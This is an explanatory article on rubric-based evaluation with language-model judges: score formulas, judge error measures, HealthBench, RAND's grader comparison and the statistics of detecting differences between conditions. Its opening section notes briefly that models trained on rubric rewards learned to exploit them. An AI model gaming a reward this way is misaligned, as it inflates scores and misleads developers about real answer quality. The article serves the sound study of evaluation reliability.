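# Using a language model and a rubric to compare conditions: when the difference in scores can be trusted

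## What a rubric score is and what it means to compare two conditions

Rubric-based evaluation means grading a language model's free-text answers against a written list of requirements, called a rubric. Each requirement is a rubric item (many papers write "criterion"). In most current work, a second language model, known as the judge, does the grading. Developers use the method for tasks that have no single right answer, such as medical advice, research reports and essays. They also use it to test whether a new version of a model beats the old one, or whether an extra instruction improves a model's answers. Each set-up in such a comparison is called a condition.

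Rubrics come from schools. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes a school rubric as a scoring guide that lists the aspects of an answer a marker should assess. The survey distinguishes the rubric, which is the standard, from the judge, which applies it. A judge can work without a rubric and give one overall mark.

The practice began in roughly that way in 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 mark each turn of 80 two-turn conversations out of ten, then averaged the 160 marks. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, asked for one broad quality at a time, such as the coherence of a news summary on a scale from 1 to 5, and found that on some tasks a single digit dominated the scores. By 2025 much finer rubrics were in use. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic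 Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 rubric items for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. In 2025 and 2026 developers also began using rubric scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards higher-scoring answers. Much of the evidence about the faults of these scores comes from models that learned to exploit them.

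### Items, weights and the usual score

For each item the judge returns a verdict, usually yes or no, often with a sentence of explanation. One of the judge prompts in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) contains the user's request, the response and a single item, with an instruction to ignore all other aspects of quality. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for this kind of grading, also calls the judge separately for each item, so that the verdict on one item doesn't influence the next. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole rubric into one call.

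Items usually carry weights, because some matter more than others. Write $w_i$ for the weight of item $i$, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the judge passes the item and 0 if it fails it. The usual score is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If a rubric has three items with weights 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the items worth 5 and 2 gets a score $S$ of 7/10, or 0.70. A condition's score is the average of $S$ over all the prompts.

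Rubric writers sometimes give a negative weight to behaviour that a response should avoid, and there are two conventions for including these penalties in the score. Mahmoud and colleagues credit a response with the weight of every penalty it avoids and divide by the sum of all weights, ignoring their signs. Autorubric and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtract the weight of every penalty the response incurs, divide by the sum of the positive weights alone, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Two scores are comparable only if they were calculated using the same convention. For example, if a rubric has two requirements worth 5 and 3 and a penalty of 2, a response that meets the larger requirement and avoids the penalty scores 0.70 under the first convention and 0.63 under the second. A blank page scores 0.20 under the first and 0 under the second.

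Because the formula is a sum, a response that misses a critical item can also make up the points on easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out. Two conditions can therefore have the same average score but quite different strengths and weaknesses.

### Presence, absence and conditional items

A presence item requires a response to include something, such as "tells the reader to see a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days". An absence item requires it to avoid something, such as "does not recommend antibiotics for a cold". A blank response therefore fails the fever item but passes the antibiotics item.

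*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classifies doubtful items as presence or absence by their wording, before anyone looks at a response. A presence item is still a presence item when a response fails it. "Correctly states that X" counts as presence because it requires a particular fact. An item that both requires and forbids something ("lists the common causes and invents no statistics") counts as absence, and a response must satisfy both halves to pass.

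Presence items carry most of the weight in practice. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 items from 500 prompts and found that presence items accounted for 90.2% of the weight and absence items for 8.6%. On HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Their absence class is a little broader than the word suggests, because it includes every item where the judge must check for itself whether a statement is true.

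A conditional item, such as "if the response recommends a drug, it names the risks", applies only when its condition holds. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a penalty for leaving out a disclaimer about medical uncertainty, which should count mainly when the response offers clinical advice. The plain weighted sum counts every item for every response, whether or not the item's condition holds.

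A rubric item whose if-clause concerns the prompt ("if the user is pregnant") applies equally often in both conditions, because both receive the same prompts. But an item whose if-clause concerns the response can apply often in one condition and rarely in the other, which makes their scores harder to compare. *RubricBench* (2026) avoided this problem by having annotators write two to ten items per instruction before seeing any response, and by excluding any item that depends on features of a particular response. This exclusion would remove the drug item above, a requirement that many doctors would want to keep.

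### Scoring one response or comparing two

In pointwise scoring, the judge grades each response on its own, and the researcher subtracts one condition's average score from the other's. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two responses to the same prompt, one from each condition, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The result is a win rate, the share of prompts on which one condition beats the other. It does not measure how good either condition is in absolute terms.

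Zheng and colleagues described the trade-off between pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison in 2023. Pointwise scoring may miss subtle differences between two responses, and its scores are likely to shift if the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison scales badly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but this is hardly a problem in a study with two conditions, where each prompt yields one pair. A more serious weakness is position bias, a preference for whichever response comes first or second. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. To address this, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same response won twice.

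### Measuring how good the judge is

A judge is reliable if it would give the same response the same score again, and valid if its scores measure the quality they are meant to measure. For example, a judge that passes every response for sounding confident is perfectly reliable, but its scores are not valid if the rubric is meant to measure something else, such as accuracy. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the social sciences, where random errors reduce reliability and systematic errors reduce validity. Using more prompts averages out random errors but not systematic ones.

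*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the two properties separately by editing responses, sometimes changing the quality being judged and sometimes leaving it the same. A good judge should change its verdict in the first case and keep it in the second. Judges that scored 0.945 for staying steady under the harmless edits scored only 0.319 for responding to the edits that mattered, a weakness that running the judge twice would not have revealed.

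To put numbers on a judge's errors, researchers compare its verdicts with labels that they treat as the truth, usually from human raters. (Chehbouni and colleagues warn that the human labels may themselves be poor, since studies often collect them with vague or inconsistent instructions.) Rao and Callison-Burch provide a convenient case. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, decided whether each of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations was factually accurate, and they set the verdicts against reference labels:

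| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item truly met | 70 | 2 | 72 |
| Item truly unmet | 11 | 17 | 28 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly met items that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of truly unmet items that it fails. With $TP$ and $FN$ for the true items passed and failed, and $TN$ and $FP$ for the untrue items failed and passed:

$$Se = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{70}{72} = 0.97 \qquad Sp = \frac{TN}{TN+FP} = \frac{17}{28} = 0.61$$

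This judge almost never rejects an accurate conversation, but it waves through 39% of the inaccurate ones. Youden's J combines the two rates:

$$J = Se + Sp - 1 = 0.58$$

J is also the judge's pass rate on met items (97%) minus its pass rate on unmet items (39%). J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses or passes everything, because such a judge passes met and unmet items at the same rate.

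Cohen's kappa starts from plain agreement and removes the part that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 87 out of 100. The judge passed 81% of the conversations, and 72% of the labels were passes, so two raters passing conversations at random at those rates would agree with probability $p_e = 0.81 \times 0.72 + 0.19 \times 0.28 = 0.636$. Kappa is then 0.64. The correction matters because a judge that passed all 100 conversations would agree with the labels 72% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

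A published false-positive rate may be a share of all verdicts rather than a share of actual negatives. Mahmoud and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, on medical prompts, had 82.9% agreement with a panel of stronger judges, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts, and specificity is not 100% minus 10.3%. The judge in the table above has a false-positive rate of 39% as a share of actual negatives, but 11% as a share of all verdicts.

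### A running example

Suppose a developer has a model that answers health questions from the public. The developer wants to know whether to add a system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of every user's message, that asks for short answers and tells the model to leave the choice of drugs to a doctor. The model answers the same prompts with the addition and without it, which gives two conditions. A judge scores both sets of responses, pointwise, on ten equally weighted items. Six always apply:

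1. The response answers the question that the user asked.
2. It names the most likely cause of the problem.
3. It lists the warning signs that call for a doctor.
4. It suggests a next step that the user can take.
5. It makes no false medical claim.
6. It does not present a diagnosis as certain.

The other four are conditional:

7. If the response recommends a drug, it names the risks.
8. If it gives a dose, it states the ages for which the dose holds.
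9. If it suggests a home remedy, it describes how good the evidence is.
10. If it cites a study, it gives enough detail to find it.

Each item is worth 0.1, so a response that meets eight of them scores 0.80. The new instruction will probably lead the model to recommend fewer drugs, and items 7 and 8 will then apply less often in one condition than in the other. The result can therefore depend on whether the judge passes, fails or skips an item that doesn't apply.

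The developer has little use for either average alone. The quantity wanted is the difference, and its errors behave differently from the errors of the scores. Let $D$ be the true difference between the average with the system prompt and the average without it, and let $e_1$ and $e_0$ be the amounts by which the judge overstates those two averages. The difference that the developer observes is

$$\hat{D} = D + (e_1 - e_0)$$

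If the judge's scores are 0.15 too high in both conditions, the difference between the conditions is still exactly right. Unequal judge error, a difference in the judge's accuracy between conditions, can create a false difference even when both scores are closer to the truth. Suppose the true average is 0.72 in both conditions, but the judge's scores average 0.80 with the system prompt and 0.75 without it. Neither average looks odd or is off by more than 0.08, but the developer sees an improvement of 0.05 where there is none.

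Real comparisons can change in this way when the judge changes. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade the same reports from AI research assistants on 65 questions, with the same rubrics. OpenAI's system scored 0.620 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.771 from Gemini 3 Flash. Google's system scored higher with both judges, but its lead was 0.072 with Claude (p = 0.003) and 0.039 with Gemini (p = 0.219), so the strength of the evidence for a real lead depended on the judge. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a medical model pipeline, graded HealthBench responses with Gemma-4-31B in place of the original GPT-4.1. The new judge was more lenient on items written for a single conversation and stricter on the general items that physicians had agreed on. The paper concluded that subtracting a single constant could not remove the difference between judges, and it compared models only under one judge.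 That is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't correct for a judge that treats short, cautious answers differently from long ones.

Researchers disagree about how to get a trustworthy difference in scores. Some think the judge should score each response separately on every rubric item, so that anyone can trace a change in the average to the items behind it. Others would have the judge compare the two responses to each prompt directly instead of subtracting scores, since a small difference is easier to detect side by side. A third group takes a more statistical approach. They keep the judge's scores but correct them by estimating how often the judge is wrong, using a calibration set of responses that both humans and the judge have labelled.

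## The case for scoring responses item by item

An itemised rubric leaves less for the judge to decide than a single broad mark does. A judge that rates a medical answer out of ten must decide what makes such an answer good, how much a missing warning matters and what separates a 6 from a 7, and two judges can decide differently. With a yes-or-no item such as "lists the warning signs that call for a doctor", the rubric's writer has settled most of these questions in advance. Rao and Callison-Burch borrow a rule from educational measurement that each item should describe something observable. The rule allows "The response cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" but excludes "The response demonstrates excellent research".

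Human raters also find broad scales hard. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a review of health-care studies, describes raters who struggled to tell neighbouring points on a scale apart, and recommends breaking broad concepts into specific judgements. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, tested this with language-model judges. The rank correlation between judges was 0.35 when they scored answers on a few abstract qualities, and 0.82 when they used a fixed checklist for each question. However, the benchmark has no comparison with human experts yet, and judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested automatic judges on seven sets of responses with ordered scales, and on all seven the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters.

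Separate items should also prevent the halo effect, in which a judge's impression of one quality affects its score for another. For example, a fluent answer may get credit for accuracy that it lacks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 judges marking essays, found an average halo correlation of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. But when the audit compared judges and trained people on the same marking scheme, no judge showed more halo than the more susceptible of the two human raters. The audit treats the extent of the halo effect in language models as unresolved.

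For a study of two conditions, the strongest argument is that the difference breaks down exactly into items. Suppose every response faces the same rubric, and write $p_{i1}$ and $p_{i0}$ for the shares of responses that pass item $i$ with and without the change. Then

$$\hat{D} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(p_{i1}-p_{i0})}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the running example, the new system prompt might raise the pass rate on item 6 (does not present a diagnosis as certain) from 50% to 80%, and lower it on item 3 (lists the warning signs) from 80% to 60%. If nothing else changes, the total score rises by only 0.1 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.01. From the total alone, the developer would conclude that the prompt did almost nothing. The item scores show that responses became more cautious about diagnosis but listed the warning signs less often, which could harm someone.

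Rao and Callison-Burch saw something similar when they revised the instructions of a small model that reviews scientific papers. The average score on a ten-item rubric rose from 0.47 to 0.85, but the share of concise reviews fell from 100% to 50%, and 40% to 60% of reviews still contained invented details. The test covered only ten papers, but a single overall mark would have hidden both problems.

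### HealthBench and its test of the grader

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores responses item by item on a large scale. Each of its 5,000 conversations has its own rubric, and each of the 48,562 items is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Telling the user that antibiotics do not treat viral infections earns 7 points, while recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose loses 8. In the 3,474 rubrics that the study used, about 30% of the items described something to avoid.

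Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the benchmark, gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who is nervous about starting insulin. The rubric has four positive items: explaining why doctors prescribe insulin (5 points), giving safety advice (7), addressing her fear of needles (6) and telling her to consult her care team about doses (4). It deducts points for fabricated information (−8) and for an overly complex explanation (−2). The judge considers each item in a separate call. A response that meets all four positive items and incurs no penalty scores 22/22, or 1. If it also fabricated something, it would score 14/22, or 0.64.

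A response that fabricates and earns no other points gets −8/22, or −0.36. HealthBench keeps negative scores for single responses and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1, whereas Autorubric applies the limit to each response. If one response scores 1 and another −0.36, their average is 0.32 under HealthBench's rule and 0.50 under Autorubric's. A condition with a few very harmful responses therefore gets a lower average under HealthBench's rule.

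Each conversation has its own rubric, so a researcher cannot track a single item across all 5,000 conversations. But each item has a label for the quality it concerns, such as accuracy (33% of items), completeness (39%) or awareness of context (16%). Agnoli and colleagues used these labels when they graded the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall. They lost more points for omissions than for errors, earning 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness.

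HealthBench also comes with a test of the judge. For Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, the interest lay in the physicians' side of it: 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each a response paired with one item. The test scores a judge by its macro F1 against these verdicts. F1 combines two things, how many of the judge's verdicts of one kind are right and how many of the true cases of that kind it finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "unmet":

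$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN} + \frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

The judge in the previous section's table of 100 conversations has an F1 of 0.92 on met items and 0.72 on unmet ones, which average to a macro F1 of 0.82. A judge that marked every item as met would have a macro F1 of 0.42.

*HealthBench* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on its test of agreement with physicians, and concludes that the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 randomly chosen examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 between physicians. *MeditronFO* reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for physicians. But in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, the judges scored lower than physicians. On 52 of the original English cases, they scored between 0.667 and 0.674, while the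 physicians' agreement with each other was 0.728. That subset is too small to overturn the larger tests, but it makes it less certain that models match physicians.

Parity is also a modest standard here, because the physicians split on 22.5% of cases even though they were answering yes-or-no questions. In the Japanese study, pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of items (kappa 0.51), and their total scores for the same response differed by 0.235 on average. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of item explained at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and almost all the rest belonged to particular cases. Disagreement was more common when the user's message was ambiguous or lacked context. This is evidence against the idea that small questions remove most of the subjectivity. However, the test uses only 34 general items, most of which call for a value judgement,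 and physicians might agree more on a specific item, such as one about warfarin. For the same reason, the test doesn't show how well the judge handles the items written for single conversations, which make up most of the benchmark.

A judge that does well on the test can still change the result of a comparison. Inspect Evals tried three judges on the test, found no significant difference between them and kept GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, OpenAI had reported scores on HealthBench's hard subset of 0.08 for o1 and 0.02 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the rerun with GPT-4o-mini, o1 scored 0.180 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205, so o1 no longer led. The rerun also used 250 conversations and newly generated responses, so the judge may not be the only cause of the change.

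### Yes-or-no items against Likert scales

*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) compares formats more directly. A Google team broke Likert and open-ended questions about diabetes, heart disease and obesity into a longer list of yes-or-no items. A Likert scale offers ordered options, such as 1 to 5 from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and is common in health evaluation. Agreement between raters was significantly higher with the yes-or-no items, as measured by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses rather than differences between raters.

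Human raters took too long to score the longer list, so the team kept only the items relevant to each response. The shorter list took about half as long as the Likert questions. The time saved therefore came from dropping items as well as from asking simpler questions.

The team then tested whether better responses scored higher than worse ones, which is close to what a developer comparing two conditions needs. Using health data from 141 people with metabolic conditions, they had a model answer questions about each person twice. The first prompt contained all the person's data, while the second left out the most important biomarkers and told the model not to use personal data. An automatic judge scored both responses, and the team subtracted the second score from the first. The difference was consistently large and positive with yes-or-no items, but smaller and inconsistent with Likert scales.

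This is good evidence that an itemised rubric can detect a drop in quality that a Likert scale misses. It is weaker evidence for the yes-or-no format itself, because the new rubric also had many more questions than the old one, and averaging over more questions reduces noise whatever the format. The worse responses were also missing information, which is easy to detect with specific items. The result doesn't show whether the same rubric would detect a worse tone or poorer reasoning, and Metwally and McDuff accept that a Likert scale's finer gradations are sometimes useful.

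### RAND's test of five grading methods

The clearest evidence against splitting up the judge's task comes from the research organisation RAND. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of getting a language model to score a response:

- a single prompt containing the whole rubric;
- a rubric that a language model had rewritten in more detail;
- a list of items, with a separate yes-or-no call for each;
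- a decomposition, in which a language model turned a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria;
- a prompt that DSPy, an optimisation tool, had tuned on synthetic examples.

RAND tested these methods with five judge models on school essays, answers to biology questions, logs of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. It measured error as the average distance from the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale. The single prompt did best overall, and RAND recommends it as the default.

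The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, mostly reflects the improvement in models, because it compares the single prompt on newer models with the same kind of prompt on weaker baseline models. To test itemised scoring, the methods have to be compared on the same model, and in that comparison decomposition did badly. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 0.098 with the single prompt and 0.235 with the sub-criteria. On the essays, the two methods were almost level for GPT-4.1 (0.134 and 0.136), but GPT-4o's error rose from 0.119 to 0.155 with the sub-criteria.

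These results are evidence against rubrics that a machine has split into items, but they are weaker evidence about items that experts wrote. The essay markers had given one overall mark from 1 to 6, so the test favored methods that reproduce an overall impression. For the harmful requests, the human raters had judged only whether the model complied, so splitting that question into nine parts could add little.

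The list of items is nearer to what advocates recommend. Dev and colleagues tried it on the two biology tasks:

| Judge model | Biology answers: single prompt | Biology answers: one call per item | DNA orders: single prompt | DNA orders: one call per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
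| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |

On the biology answers, separate calls reduced the error of the three smaller models and slightly increased that of the two larger ones. With only 48 answers, the confidence intervals overlap in every row. On the DNA orders, separate calls were worse for all five models.

The biology answers already had expert lists of 1 to 22 items, and the judge saw the list under both methods, so the experiment compares two ways of applying an itemised rubric. It does not show whether an itemised rubric beats a general one. It suggests that a capable model can judge several items separately within one call. The later paper by Rao and Callison-Burch supports this with newer models. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both item by item and with the whole rubric at once, and their main conclusions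 held in both cases. Separate calls cost up to 1.8 times as much, which is a small expense for a study of two conditions, but there is little evidence that they improve accuracy. RAND measured errors in individual scores, not in the difference between conditions, so a method with larger but more consistent errors could still give the better comparison.

### What Autorubric's benchmarks support

The three benchmarks in the Autorubric paper show in detail how a judge performs on each item. They don't compare itemised scores with an overall mark for the same responses, so they cannot show that itemised scoring is more accurate.

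RiceChem contains 1,240 students' answers to four college chemistry questions, which teaching assistants marked against 27 yes-or-no items. On 819 held-out decisions, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the teaching assistants 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% after seeing five marked examples per item. The examples corrected 54 decisions but introduced 32 errors. Rao and Callison-Burch treat the gain as descriptive, since several decisions concern the same student's answer. A much smaller model that other researchers trained on the marked answers reached 86.8%. The three newer models in the later paper were still below that, with 76.1% to 79.2% agreement on a sample of the same data, without examples.

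The average conceals large differences between items, as a separate run with five examples showed:

| What the item requires | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The fifth electron feels a higher core charge | 96.9% | 0.93 |
| The elements combine to form compounds | 93.1% | 0.00 |
| A partial explanation of how potential energy relates to ionisation energy | 15.6% | −0.39 |

On the second item, almost every student was right, so a judge could reach 93.1% by passing everyone. On the third, the judge gave credit for partial explanations where the teaching assistants had not. A negative kappa means that the judge passed answers more often when they did not meet the item than when they did, so a real improvement would look like a decline. Each figure is imprecise because it rests on about 30 answers. This is still the advocates' best evidence, because a developer who saw only the 81%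 average would not know that one item was moving the score in the wrong direction.

CHARM-100, the benchmark of synthetic chatbot conversations from which the previous section took its table, has one yes-or-no item on factual accuracy, four items on ordered scales, and one on length. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label exactly on 87.0% of the factual verdicts, but on only 38% to 58% of the ordered ones. This gap doesn't show that yes-or-no items are more reliable, because a judge choosing between two options is right by chance more often than one choosing among four. Always giving the most common label would score 72% on factual accuracy and 36% on naturalness, one of the ordered items. The judge beat that baseline by 15 points on factual accuracy and by 22 on naturalness, where it scored 58%. The benchmark also has only one yes-or-no item, so the effect of the format can't be separated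 from the effect of the topic.

The judge's total scores on CHARM-100 were 0.17 too high on average. The excess varied, so it can't be relied on to cancel in a comparison. The judge marked 27 of the 28 conversations labelled "somewhat satisfied" as "very satisfied", along with all 19 labelled "very satisfied". Its scores would have barely changed if users had moved from somewhat to very satisfied. The direction of the error isn't predictable either. In the later paper by Rao and Callison-Burch, the language-model judges were harsher than human raters on six of the seven sets with ordered scales.

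ResearcherBench tests itemised scores by using 931 weighted yes-or-no items to compare systems. In the previous section's example, which came from this benchmark, Google's research assistant had a significant lead over OpenAI's with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge but not with Gemini 3 Flash. The judges may still agree about the lead, because the 95% interval from Gemini 3 Flash, −0.025 to 0.097, includes Claude's estimate of about 0.07. Both judges also ranked Google first, OpenAI second and xAI third overall. But they put the three systems in the same order on only 23% of individual questions and agreed on the best one on 57%, so the shared ranking is weaker support than it looks. The benchmark's creators, using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, had OpenAI slightly ahead of Google, 0.703 to 0.693.

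The item verdicts help locate the problem. The judges disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts, and in 452 of those Gemini 3 Flash passed an item that Claude failed. Disagreement was more common on items that called for critical analysis (28%) than on items about depth or listing things (14% to 15%). Gemini 3 Flash's leniency also varied by company, adding 0.151 to OpenAI's score, 0.118 to Google's and 0.039 to xAI's. A developer can see these patterns in the item scores and choose which items to reread. The scores can't show which judge was right, because nobody had labelled these responses independently.

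## The case for comparing responses directly

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone described this in 1927, and examiners have since used paired comparisons to grade essays. Advocates of pairwise comparison expect the same to be true of language-model judges.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested direct comparison against rubric scoring with lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 produced work for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, set by asking for excellent, good or intermediate analysis. Then 51 practising lawyers either scored the outputs against expert-written rubrics or compared them in pairs. Comparisons favoured the output intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores 54.2%. With all the judgments on each task pooled, the average rank correlation with the intended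 order was 0.908 for comparison and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparison was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring. All eight language-model judges also favoured the intended better output more often when comparing than when scoring with rubrics.

The win rates are a better guide to the size of this advantage than the correlations. With only three levels per task, swapping two neighbouring levels lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, and pooling turns a modest edge in single verdicts into a nearly perfect order. The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the differences in quality, since about three-quarters of the item-by-item comparisons between levels were ties. The better outputs were usually longer, too. After collecting 300 further comparisons in which the worse output was longer, Yang and colleagues estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance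 preference for the better output was associated with length. This matters for the running example because the new system prompt asks for short answers.

### The limit on a single judge

The statistical argument for comparison comes from *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), an analysis of 350,000 judgments. Anand tested 14 models with three prompt configurations each, for a total of 42 "systems", or conditions. Nine judges scored each response three times, with one overall mark from 0 to 5. The prompts came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a fourth set that Anand chose because it separated systems well.

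Let $X_{spjr}$ be the score that judge $j$ gives, on run $r$, to system $s$'s response to prompt $p$. Anand's model splits it into parts:

$$X_{spjr} = \mu + \nu_s + \nu_p + \nu_j + \nu_{sp} + \nu_{sj} + \nu_{pj} + \nu_{spj} + \epsilon_{spjr}$$

Here $\nu_s$ is the difference between systems that the researcher wants to measure. The term $\nu_p$ is high for an easy prompt, and $\nu_j$ is high for a lenient judge. The term $\nu_{sj}$ is a judge's extra leniency towards one system. In the running example, a judge that scores short, cautious answers too highly would have a high $\nu_{sj}$ for the condition with the new system prompt.

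If two systems answer the same prompts and face the same judges, $\nu_p$, $\nu_j$ and $\nu_{pj}$ cancel when the researcher subtracts one average from the other. The terms that involve the system remain. With $n_p$ prompts, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs, they give each system's average an error variance of

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sp}^2}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_{spj}^2}{n_p n_j} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_p n_j n_r}$$

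More prompts reduce every term except the second. A judge's leniency towards a system is present on every prompt, so averaging over prompts leaves it intact, and only more judges can reduce it. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured averages that comes from real differences between systems:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

With one judge and ever more prompts, all that remains of $\sigma_\delta^2$ is $\sigma_{sj}^2$, and reliability approaches

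$$R_{\max} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

This is the single-judge limit. Its existence follows from the algebra, but its value depends on the prompts, the rubric and the judges. Anand included three of the nine judges only to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an old one and a duplicate. Anand treats the results from the six current judges as the main ones.

| Prompts | Limit, nine judges | Limit, six current judges | Smallest detectable difference (usual number of prompts) |
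|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 0.54 (80) |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 0.41 (805) |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 1.24 (30) |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 0.61 (500) |

The last column is for a single judge and a single run, based on the nine-judge data. The formula for it is

$$1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$$

The factor of 2 is there because both averages contain error. On MT-Bench's prompts, $\sigma_s^2$ was 0.044, and the limit of 0.600 implies a $\sigma_{sj}^2$ of about 0.029. The smallest detectable difference is 0.63 points with 30 prompts and 0.54 with 80. With unlimited prompts, it would still be about 0.47.

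Anand also collected 60 improvements from published papers and converted them to the same scale. The median was 0.28 points, below every figure in the last column. The comparison is fairest for the 17 improvements on MT-Bench, all of which were under 0.54 points. Most of the other papers used their own rubrics, and nobody has measured the detectable differences for those.

The single-judge limit matters to a researcher who wants a conclusion that would hold with a different judge. A developer who always uses the same judge can detect smaller differences, but those differences may reflect that judge's preferences rather than quality.

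The result is also limited as evidence against itemised scoring, because Anand's judges gave one overall mark. When they used MT-Bench's own instructions, which include a wider scale and some reference answers, the limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data. A good list of items might raise it too, but the only evidence on this in Anand's paper is unfavourable. In a preliminary trial with five systems and one judge, a checklist separated the systems about a quarter as well as the overall mark did.

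### What changes when the judge compares

Anand then had four judges compare responses from 12 systems with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. For the 11 systems with complete data, the variance between systems was 0.0801 and the system-by-judge variance was 0.0011. The single-judge limit was therefore 0.0801/0.0812, or 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1). Judges that give the same answer different scores, such as 3 and 4, apparently tend to agree on whether it beats another answer.

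The systems in this test ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.4-mini, and their win rates from 10% to 87%. Such a wide spread raises $\sigma_s^2$ and makes any judge look reliable. Without the models from 2023, the limit was still 0.954 to 0.974, but the lower end of the interval was 0.824, which is below three of the four pointwise limits for current judges. Direct comparison probably has a real advantage, but its size is uncertain.

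Two conditions in a typical study are much closer together than these systems, so the smallest detectable difference is more useful. With one judge, it was 19.1 percentage points of win rate for 30 prompts and 10.1 points for 500. Anand's variances imply that it can't fall below about 9 points however many prompts are added, because $1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.0011}$ is 0.092. Of 53 published improvements in win rate, with a median of 7.0 points, 37 were too small to detect at the benchmarks' usual size. These figures apply when two systems are each compared with the same third system. Comparing two conditions directly yields one win rate instead of two and should be more precise, but Anand did not test that design.

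High reliability also doesn't mean the judges are right. On a set of summaries with expert ratings, Anand found that adding prompts and judges raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, while the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

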